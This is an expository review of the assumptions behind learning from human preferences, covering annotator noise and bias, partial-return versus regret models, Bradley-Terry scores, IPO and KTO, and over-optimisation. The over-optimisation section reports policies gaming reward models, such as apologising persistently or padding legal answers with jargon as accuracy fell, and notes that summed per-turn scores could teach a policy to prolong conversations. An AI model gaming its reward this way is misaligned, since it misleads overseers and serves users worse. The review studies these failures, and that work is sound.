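The simplest defence is that people give stable answers when one response is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks are like this. In their own data, 89% of people gave ratings within 15 points of each other on an unambiguous pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The lean they found does little to weaken this defence, because it concerns harm ratings across a wide range of prompts, many of them contentious. But the defence applies to only part of the RLHF data, because two samples from the same language model are often about equally good.

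For closer pairs, a defender of the assumption can say that an unstable choice still expresses a weak preference. If an annotator picks the warm reply to the nervous presenter 75% of the time because different considerations come to mind on different occasions, a score gap of log 3 is a fair summary. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, provided that the considerations are legitimate. Non-attitudes can also be fairly harmless in pairwise data. A person who chooses at random between two greetings picks each about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model correctly gives the greetings equal scores.

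This defence fails if annotators without a view tend to favour one reply. Suppose that 70% of annotators have a view and split evenly between the warm and blunt replies. The other 30% have no view and pick the warm reply 80% of the time because it is longer. The warm reply then wins 59% of comparisons and gets a score lead of 0.36, which comes entirely from people with no preference. Recruiting more annotators would make the 59% estimate more precise but would not remove the lead.

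High reliability does not rule out a lean that annotators share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbots' replies, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the results. The reliability of the overall preferences was about 0.97, so the averages were reproducible, but a shared lean would be just as reproducible.

A third defence is to use a richer noise model. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, has users compare responses from two different language models and estimates how attentive each user is. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard noise models are least able to handle a lean in one direction. This is true of models with symmetric noise, but developers can add a term for the lean, just as they can for a response's position on the screen.

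Deciding which answers the term should correct is harder. With one answer per item, an annotator with settled permissive views can look the same as one who has no settled views and tends to click the permissive option. Correcting the first annotator's answers would erase a real difference in values, but leaving the second annotator's answers uncorrected would train the policy on an artefact.

Repeating items can help distinguish stable preferences from unstable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Repeats would identify annotators whose answers change, but someone who always picks the longer reply would still answer consistently. To detect that habit, developers would also need to vary features such as length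 and wording.

### Answers intended to teach an AI

People with a stable preference may also answer differently because they know what their answer will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

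Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, and received a small percentage of one randomly chosen result as a bonus. The experimenters told some of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. In a second experiment, the experimenters told another group that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves, so self-interest does not seem to explain the extra rejections.

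The effect can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports five experiments. The researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that their answers would not train an AI this time. Those who had previously trained one kept to their changed behaviour, so the task had altered how they chose as well as recording their choices.

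It is less clear that people change their answers strategically. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU article about the research, warns developers that people "will intentionally change their behavior". But later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) suggest that the change is more intuitive than calculated. Participants could have earned more, both immediately and later, by teaching an AI to accept unfair offers, but they rejected those offers anyway.

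*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a narrower concept of strategic behaviour. It calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever data the others provide. The Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting. The ultimatum players gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers, which is a different motive.

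The ultimatum game also differs from annotation because rejecting an offer costs the player money and expresses a view about fairness. An annotator who compares two pieces of advice about a presentation gives up nothing by choosing either. Still, paid annotators usually know they are training an AI, while people who pick a reply during an ordinary chat may be thinking only about their own needs. A user might like a flattering reply but not want an AI to flatter everyone. Both preferences could be genuine and stable, and which one developers record would depend on whom they ask and how they describe the task.

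## Summed reward as a model of how people judge behaviour

Annotators read a chatbot's complete reply, but a clip of a robot or a game usually shows them only part of a longer task. Most researchers assume that people judge such a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. This implies that people ignore what happened before the clip and what will happen after it.

### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

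Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this assumption is flawed and propose a replacement. They call a short stretch of behaviour a segment. The standard model puts the difference in partial return through the logistic curve:

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = σ(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

Their alternative takes account of where a segment starts and ends. Let V be the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there on. If chance plays no part, then:

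regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

The part in brackets is the most the agent can still achieve after behaving as it did, so regret measures how much of the achievable total it has lost. People choose the segment with lower regret more often, again following the logistic curve.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars moving fast near a brick wall. Suppose a scrape deducts 1 point and a crash deducts 10. The first car leaves a safe position and heads for the wall, and the segment ends when it can no longer avoid a crash. It has lost no points yet, so its partial return is 0, but its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The second car starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape, which was the best possible result. Its partial return is −1 and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first car, while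 the regret model predicts that almost everyone will choose the second.

When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Regret then compares each action with the best one available, using average results:

regret = sum over steps of [V(situation) − average total from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards]

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate this from change in expected return, which is partial return + V(end) − V(start) and depends on what actually happened. Without chance, it is simply regret with the sign reversed. Suppose that a $2 lottery ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, so that buying one loses $1 on average:

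| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person buys a ticket and wins | 998 | 998 | 1 |
| Person keeps the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the regret model predicts that people will prefer keeping the money to buying the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and what they are asked. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible for tasks they know little about.

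### What the choices can reveal about the reward

Knox and colleagues also asked under which model judges' choices would contain enough information to recover the best policy. They assumed that the judges follow the model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments an unlimited number of times.

If judges use partial return, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best without changing any of their choices. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. A 5-step route totals −5 and an 8-step route −8, so the shorter one is better. If we add 2 points to every step, the totals become 5 and 8. The longer route is now better, and never arriving is best. But when judges compare two three-step segments, the change adds 6 points to both, so the difference between them stays the same.

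Regret does not have this problem. When each step loses a point, moving towards the destination has zero regret. When each step earns a point, moving towards it gives up points and so has positive regret. The judges' choices therefore change along with the best policy. The general proof uses the fact that only optimal behaviour has zero regret. Unlimited comparisons reveal which segments have the lowest regret, and these segments determine the best policies.

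Partial return can also fail when the judges make no errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one has an equal chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A judge who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so the rankings don't show whether the risk is worth taking. With segments of a single step, partial return also can't reveal the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

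Developers can work around the constant by giving every task a fixed length, as many researchers have, including Christiano and colleagues. Adding a constant then changes all totals equally. Developers can also include pairs in which one segment finishes the task early. Adding 2 points per step then adds 6 points to a three-step segment but only 4 to one that ends after two steps, which changes the predicted choice.

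These proofs concern what the choices could reveal if people followed each model. Whether people do follow either one is a separate question.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge the movements of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the task. Each step took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while each coin added a point and each roadblock subtracted one. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, and people practised driving the van before judging its movements.

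Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They calculated each segment's partial return and regret from the reward they had taught, fitted one scaling factor for each model, and tested its predictions on held-out choices:

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
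| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, and summed reward's loss of 0.62 corresponds to 54%. Some of this loss was unavoidable because people could call two segments equal, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

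A second test did not depend on the exact form of either model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test. This is direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices and worked out the best policy for each. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than moving at random.

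Everyone in the experiment had learned the same reward, which let the researchers calculate regret, but in real annotation nobody knows the reward. The grid was also small enough for the researchers to calculate the value of every situation. Learning with the regret model requires estimating these values for each candidate reward, which is much harder for a robot or a language model.

### Why summed reward can work anyway

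*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems trained with the partial-return model could succeed even if people judge by something closer to regret. The standard method fits one number to each step and assumes that people compare the sums. If people actually compare regret, the best-fitting number for each step is minus its regret, so the number is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A policy that maximises the sum of these numbers still chooses the best actions. It may also learn faster, because it gets immediate feedback on each decision.

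In practice the fitted numbers contain errors, and the arbitrary constant can again lead to bad behaviour. If the constant is too high, a loop that returns to its starting point can have a positive total, and the policy gets the highest total by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, training favours ending the task, even when the policy should continue.

Knox and colleagues compared this method with simply taking the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task brought the fitted numbers closer to the right level but did not fully remove the bias. The simulated judges always used regret and the tasks were small grids, so the results explain how a wrong assumption can do little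 harm but do not show that the harm is usually small.

### Changing the annotators instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three interventions on the same delivery grid, again after teaching everyone the reward. They showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to choose by one of these quantities, or replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about immediate outcomes or the quality of the decisions.

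The table shows how often people chose the segment that the intended rule favoured, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

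In each comparison, the preferences of people without the intervention matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, which supports the earlier finding. Interventions favouring regret therefore had less room to increase that match.

This complicates the failure to transfer, which affected only training in regret. The new task had a spaceship instead of a van, and different rewards. The researchers' explanation that people were tired has some support. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret rated focusing as harder than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0). But their 72.6% was only slightly below the 75.4% that training achieved on the original grid, so the high starting point may explain much of the result.

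The groups in the training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people each, after the researchers excluded many others for failing comprehension checks. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

Rewording the question can also push people towards a rule other than the intended one. In a version of the grid with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, one question was designed to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. It had no significant effect on how well that rule fitted their choices, but it made the regret model fit significantly better.

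#### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

There is a good case for telling annotators which rule to use, because two people may want the same thing from the van but answer differently if one judges its decisions and the other its results. The instruction removes this difference, which is unrelated to their goals. The experimenters had also taught everyone the reward, so they could check whether the annotators' choices led to a policy that scored well on it.

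That check shows that closer agreement with a model can be unhelpful. People trained in partial return followed that rule much more often than the control group. But the partial-return model, when fitted to their choices, often failed to produce a near-optimal policy. It did better with the choices of people trained in regret, who were following a different rule.

The likely reason is the undetermined constant. Most segments in this experiment were random, and few showed the van finishing early. During training, the researchers had also told people to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later when choosing a path, which removed information that could have made up for the missing comparisons. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early, the partial-return model produced near-optimal policies more often.

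Subjects also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 out of 7 for people trained in partial return and 6.3 for those trained in regret. The partial return group had evidently learned to give some answers they did not endorse. Developers who have not taught people a reward to check against could look for this problem by asking people without this training to judge the finished system's behaviour.

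### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour, but the system in training may never behave that well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the cliff road saves time worth 10 points and a fall loses 100. The cliff road is then the better choice only if the chance of falling is below 10%. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer a clip of the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive over the edge.

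The belief-based model keeps the regret formula but replaces the best possible policy with the one the annotator expects the agent to follow. The most useful belief is about what the agent will be able to do after training, rather than what it can do now. An accompanying proof shows that, in a simple setting with error-free choices, misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained policy's value by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, this bound is ten times the misjudgement.

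They tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs, using simulated annotators who made different assumptions about how often the agent would move at random. When the agent never did, correct assumptions led to an average score of 7.92, while assuming some randomness led to averages between 1.71 and 3.49. When the agent moved at random half the time, correct assumptions led to −7.36 and assuming perfect control led to −8.45. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, annotators who assumed perfect control produced a higher score (3.11) than those who were right (1.47).

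The human study used videos from a driving simulator. Before judging any clips, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Both drives were legal, but the faster one left less room for error.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes would favour caution more than a randomly chosen person who had seen the safe video about two times in three. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

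The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, after attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal. They also used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. Watching a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they believe about this particular car. Dandekar and colleagues did ask people which skills the car needed to learn, and the group that had seen crashes described a less safe car. But people who have just watched a crash would probably say this even if that belief was not what affected their later choices.

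Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the agent's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. They say this becomes manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative, for instance if a developer hides failures to get more favourable labels. Even representative examples show only what the agent can do now, so annotators still have to guess how much training will improve it.

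The model in *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) demands less of annotators. In this model, people add the rewards in a segment to a rough estimate of what the agent would earn if it carried on in the same way. This explains why someone would prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if both are equally far from it on average. Unlike regret, the formula does not subtract the value of the starting point, so an agent gets credit for starting in a good position. The paper's experiments compare training methods and do not test whether people judge this way. Results were best with segments of intermediate length.

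### From single replies to conversations and agents

The models are equivalent for single chatbot replies because annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, so the value of the starting point cancels out. Developers fit one number to each reply whichever model they assume.

The numbers mean different things, though, and the difference matters when a conversation continues. Suppose one reply to the nervous presenter gives advice immediately and another asks how long the talk is. An annotator who judges only immediate help will choose the advice, but one who considers the rest of the conversation may choose the question, because it allows better advice on the next turn.

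Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT called the fitted number a reward but trained the policy as though later turns did not matter. That choice needs a justification if the number is a reward. But if the number reflects regret, it already includes the later consequences, so choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct.

The two readings imply different methods for training on whole conversations. Adding up the scores from every turn would bring back the problem of the constant, because comparisons of replies to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of the scores. If every score were 2 points too high, a six-turn conversation would gain 8 points over a two-turn one just for being longer, and the policy would learn to keep users talking.

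The difference between partial return and regret is larger for agents that use computers. One agent might finish three of five subtasks but delete a file it needs for the other two, while another finishes one and prepares the rest properly. If each finished subtask earns a point, the first agent has the higher partial return and probably the higher regret. The two models agree if both agents start from the same point, finish the task and are not affected by chance. Developers could therefore ask people to compare only completed attempts, but these can be long. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes attempts with hundreds of steps and dozens of subgoals, and uses an AI judge because human evaluation is expensive. For each step, the judge decides which subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether they were feasible, and whether the agent made progress. These progress labels are closer to a change in expected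 return than to a reward already collected.

Recent work on agents has not settled which model describes people best. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark of preferences between whole attempts, but AI judges supplied the labels. Two people who checked some of the pairs agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The benchmark pairs strong attempts with lower-ranked ones and keeps a pair only if a second AI judgement confirms the order. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the close cases that could distinguish between the models of human judgement.

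*iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents on phones, gives indirect evidence about judging behaviour step by step. An AI judge that saw the whole attempt agreed with people 89% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. On the detailed grading criteria, it gave credit that people did not give in 79 cases, compared with 188 for a judge that worked step by step. The study used grades rather than preferences, and the step-by-step judge may have had other weaknesses. Testing the models directly would require people to compare pairs of unfinished attempts in which the agent that completed more subtasks left itself in a worse position.

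## Scores treated as quantities to maximise

Whether people judge behaviour by summed reward or by regret, developers end up with a score for each response and train the policy to maximise the average score. The idea that preferences can justify maximising an average comes from economics, and the idea that the score is a fixed goal worth maximising comes from control engineering. Annotators' choices between pairs of responses don't directly support either idea.

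### Preferences between gambles

A policy is a kind of gamble, because chance decides which response the user receives. Ranking policies by average score therefore requires preferences between gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about such preferences:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.
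- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.
- Independence: a person who prefers P to Q still prefers P if a coin toss might replace either one with the same third gamble.

People who meet all four conditions choose as if they were maximising the average of some score. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* applies a version of this theorem to a developer choosing between language models. The developer's preferences determine the score of every response, except for the unit of measurement and a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. If some gaps between scores for the same prompt were stretched more than others, the scores would describe a developer with different preferences.

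Annotators choose between two finished responses, neither of which is a gamble. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 1 and 2.2. A steady policy always gives the middle one, while a variable policy gives the worst or the best with equal chance. The averages are 1 and 1.1, so the variable policy is better. If we replace each score with its square root, the responses keep their order, but the averages become 1 and 0.74, so the steady policy is better. Asking a person to choose between the middle response and a gamble on the best or worst would help to settle which scale to use. On the first scale, they should take the gamble if the chance of the best response is above 45%. On the square-root scale, the chance has to be above 67%.

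Scores that rank responses correctly are therefore enough for picking the best of several finished responses, as in Sun and colleagues' defence, but not for maximising an average score.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps between scores determine how often one response is preferred to another. The original scores imply that the best response beats the middle one 77% of the time, and their square roots imply 62%, so repeated judgements could show which set predicts choices between responses. But using that set to rank gambles requires the further assumption that preferences between gambles follow the same scale.

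The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter if the policy is unconstrained. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, maximising the average win rate gives the same best policy as maximising any increasing function of the win probabilities. In the example, that policy always gives the best response. The size of the gaps does matter when a KL penalty or the network's limited capacity prevents this, as in most real training.

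Zhang and Ranganath also argue that preference data alone can justify only some form of win rate as a measure of a policy. One of their conditions is that the value of a mixture of two policies must be the weighted average of their values, so they assume the averaging that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from preferences between gambles.

### Consistency and importance

A Bradley-Terry score measures how consistently people prefer a response, not necessarily how much better it is. In the earlier example, correcting the typing error and correcting the medical mistake received the same value because people agreed equally often about both. If 99 in 100 people preferred the typing correction and only 90 in 100 preferred the medical one, the typing correction would add about twice as much to the score.

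*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that comparisons alone can't always identify the model a developer should choose. Two developers could agree on the better response to every prompt even though one cares more about medical questions and the other about style. They would label every comparison identically, so any method that uses only the comparisons must recommend the same model to both. If one model is better on medicine and the other on style, that recommendation is wrong for one of them.

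The proof assumes that choices contain no errors, but the frequency of errors might reveal how strong a preference is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reply that this works only if developers know how errors relate to strength, which they usually can't check. Even choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly may not reveal how much is at stake in each prompt. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its benefit divided by the total benefit of the two responses. Responses worth 3 and 1 on one prompt then split the choices 75 to 25, and so do responses worth 300 and 100 on another. The fitted score is the logarithm of the benefit, and the data don't show that the second prompt matters a hundred times more than the first.

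Comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, which becomes a problem when a model has to use one strategy for many questions that it can't tell apart. In an example adapted from Zhao and colleagues, answering directly is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, while checking each step is worth 0.9 on all three. Direct answers win two of the three comparisons, but checking is worth more in total, 2.7 against 2. If checking were worth only 0.1 on each question, the comparisons would come out the same way, but direct answers would be worth far more, 2 against 0.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, a model can in the worst case be worse than the best available one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies it has learned.

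They also tested whether annotation would discourage checking in practice. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and compare two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to check its work. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. That choice is reasonable when both answers are correct, but backtracking helps on questions where the first attempt is wrong.

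One remedy is to ask people how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* asked annotators what they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took them 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgements and trained models with a version of DPO that fits the gap between two responses' scores to the stated payment. In a small test with two models that differed on three prompts, the payment method favoured the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

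Results from full training runs were more mixed. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without), but the payment method did better when the researchers weighted each case by its payment (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on style. Developers would want this trade-off if the payments measure importance, but the payments were hypothetical, and people often misstate what they would spend. Zhao and colleagues point to an option that needs fewer strength ratings. A voting-theory result shows that adding a small number of them to the rankings is enough to keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor.

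### Unanimous choices and the KL penalty

Log-odds grow without limit as agreement approaches 100%. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to its score lead, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite score gap between them. The best policy multiplies A's odds against B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With an infinite gap, this factor is infinite however strong the penalty is, so the policy never writes B.

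Unanimity is common when only a few annotators label each pair, and guaranteed when only one does. If each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the better response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

In practice, a separate reward model limits the damage. Developers regularise it and it doesn't fit its data perfectly, so the gaps between its scores stay finite. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model, although developers can stop its training early.

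The proposed remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability. The policy maximises its average win rate against a fixed source of responses, minus the KL penalty. Suppose that source writes A and B equally often, and A always beats B. If a response ties with itself, A's average win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. With λ at 0.5, the best policy multiplies A's odds by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, instead of eliminating B.

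Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) limits how much a unanimous preference can count, but a unanimous preference about a typing error still counts as much as one about a medical mistake. Because IPO rewards average win rates, it also favours the same responses as the Borda count. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems. The results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it harms large language models.

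*KTO* (2024) borrows a different economic theory, prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from people's choices between gambles. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, that losses weigh more than equal gains, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. KTO trains on single responses that annotators have marked as desirable or undesirable. It measures how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the starting model, compares this with a reference point based on the KL divergence, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens at both ends, so labels that the policy already fits well, or fits very badly, have little effect on training.

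Prospect theory describes many real choices better than expected utility theory does, but it describes how people react, including reactions they might regret. A developer who adopts it still has to decide whether to train for the value people perceive or the value they would endorse. The theory is also based mostly on studies of decisions about money, and an annotator reading advice about a presentation has no obvious reference point for judging gains and losses.

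### Scores read as probabilities

Developers can also misread a Bradley-Terry score as the probability of an outcome. Suppose a ball lands on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A judge sees where it landed and picks whichever of two guesses was closer. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball lands on the right, so it wins half the time, and it does equally well against "right". The best-fitting model therefore gives all three guesses equal strength. If we read those strengths as probabilities, we would conclude that the ball lands in the middle a third of the time, when it never does.

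*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a trained model. The researchers taught a small language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past another object. They simulated 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to get the exact frequency of each of the 12 possible results. On new layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

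The researchers then continued training with truthful comparisons, in which the winner was the candidate closer to what had happened. The Bradley-Terry loss moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto results that never occurred in the given situation. More comparisons did not help, because the loss reaches its minimum with probability on such results. The researchers had calculated before training that this minimum would put 37.9 points on them. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points on them.

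The model still usually identified the most likely result, so the training mainly distorted the sizes of its probabilities. The robot held back too often when it used the safety threshold that the researchers had chosen before this training, wrongly rejecting about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but required the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace. The model also placed some of the misplaced probability on physically impossible accidents. Excluding impossible results left about 29 points of misplaced probability, but this made decisions only slightly worse on average.

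The result comes from one simulated task with one model, trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge which reply is better, and developers don't treat that judgement as a forecast. The result matters more directly to developers who train a model on judgements of realism or plausibility and then use its probabilities to make decisions.

### Over-optimisation

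A reward model, unlike an engineer's energy meter, is accurate mainly on text like its training data, so maximising its score favours responses whose scores are too high. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the third output has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward is right about the two common outputs but ranks the rare, bad one highest. The table shows the best policy as the KL penalty weakens:

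| Penalty weight λ | Share of the bad output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The early gains come from writing the best output instead of the mediocre one, and the later losses from the rare one taking over.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this pattern systematically. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could track the true score throughout training. It rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from reinforcement learning followed:

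gain = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. On this curve, the policy has lost everything it gained when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too. The same formula fits these methods' win rates as judged by GPT-4, and correcting for length did not solve the problem.

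More recent cases show what policies learn to exploit. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling within the first 45 of 476 training steps, so over-optimisation can start early in training.

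#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation s. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that suit a given prompt, then:

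gain ≤ s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The limit from K resembles the limit on picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement requires many more draws. The limit from M arises because comparisons provide no information about responses that aren't in them. Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this second limit, and in practice it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

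More data extends the limit slowly. In the most favourable case, where every response suits every prompt, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful KL divergence from 9.9 to 12.2 and the maximum gain by 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, which is good evidence for slow growth, though no human supplied the labels. The theory also leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise between similar texts, so the exact figures shouldn't serve as a safety limit.

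### The score as a local guide

Most developers use the score to improve on the starting model, without believing that the highest-scoring response is the best one. They limit how far the policy moves or collect new judgements. Defending this practice requires a much weaker assumption than that the score is correct everywhere.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give it a precise form. They consider a fixed set of texts and gradually put more weight on the ones that score highest. For a small KL divergence K, the gain in human ratings is approximately:

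gain = A√K + BK

Here A is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, multiplied by the ratings' standard deviation. B is often negative, to correct for gains that are starting to level off. With a correlation of 0.5 and B at zero, a KL divergence of 0.1 raises ratings by 0.22 standard deviations, whatever the unit of the score.

The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in several sets of summaries, translations and stories, and used them to predict the gains on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. However, DPO training produced only about half the gain expected from reweighting a fixed set of texts. The researchers also tested only KL divergences up to 0.1, while experiments on over-optimisation often involve KL divergences in the tens or hundreds, so the result supports the method only for small steps.

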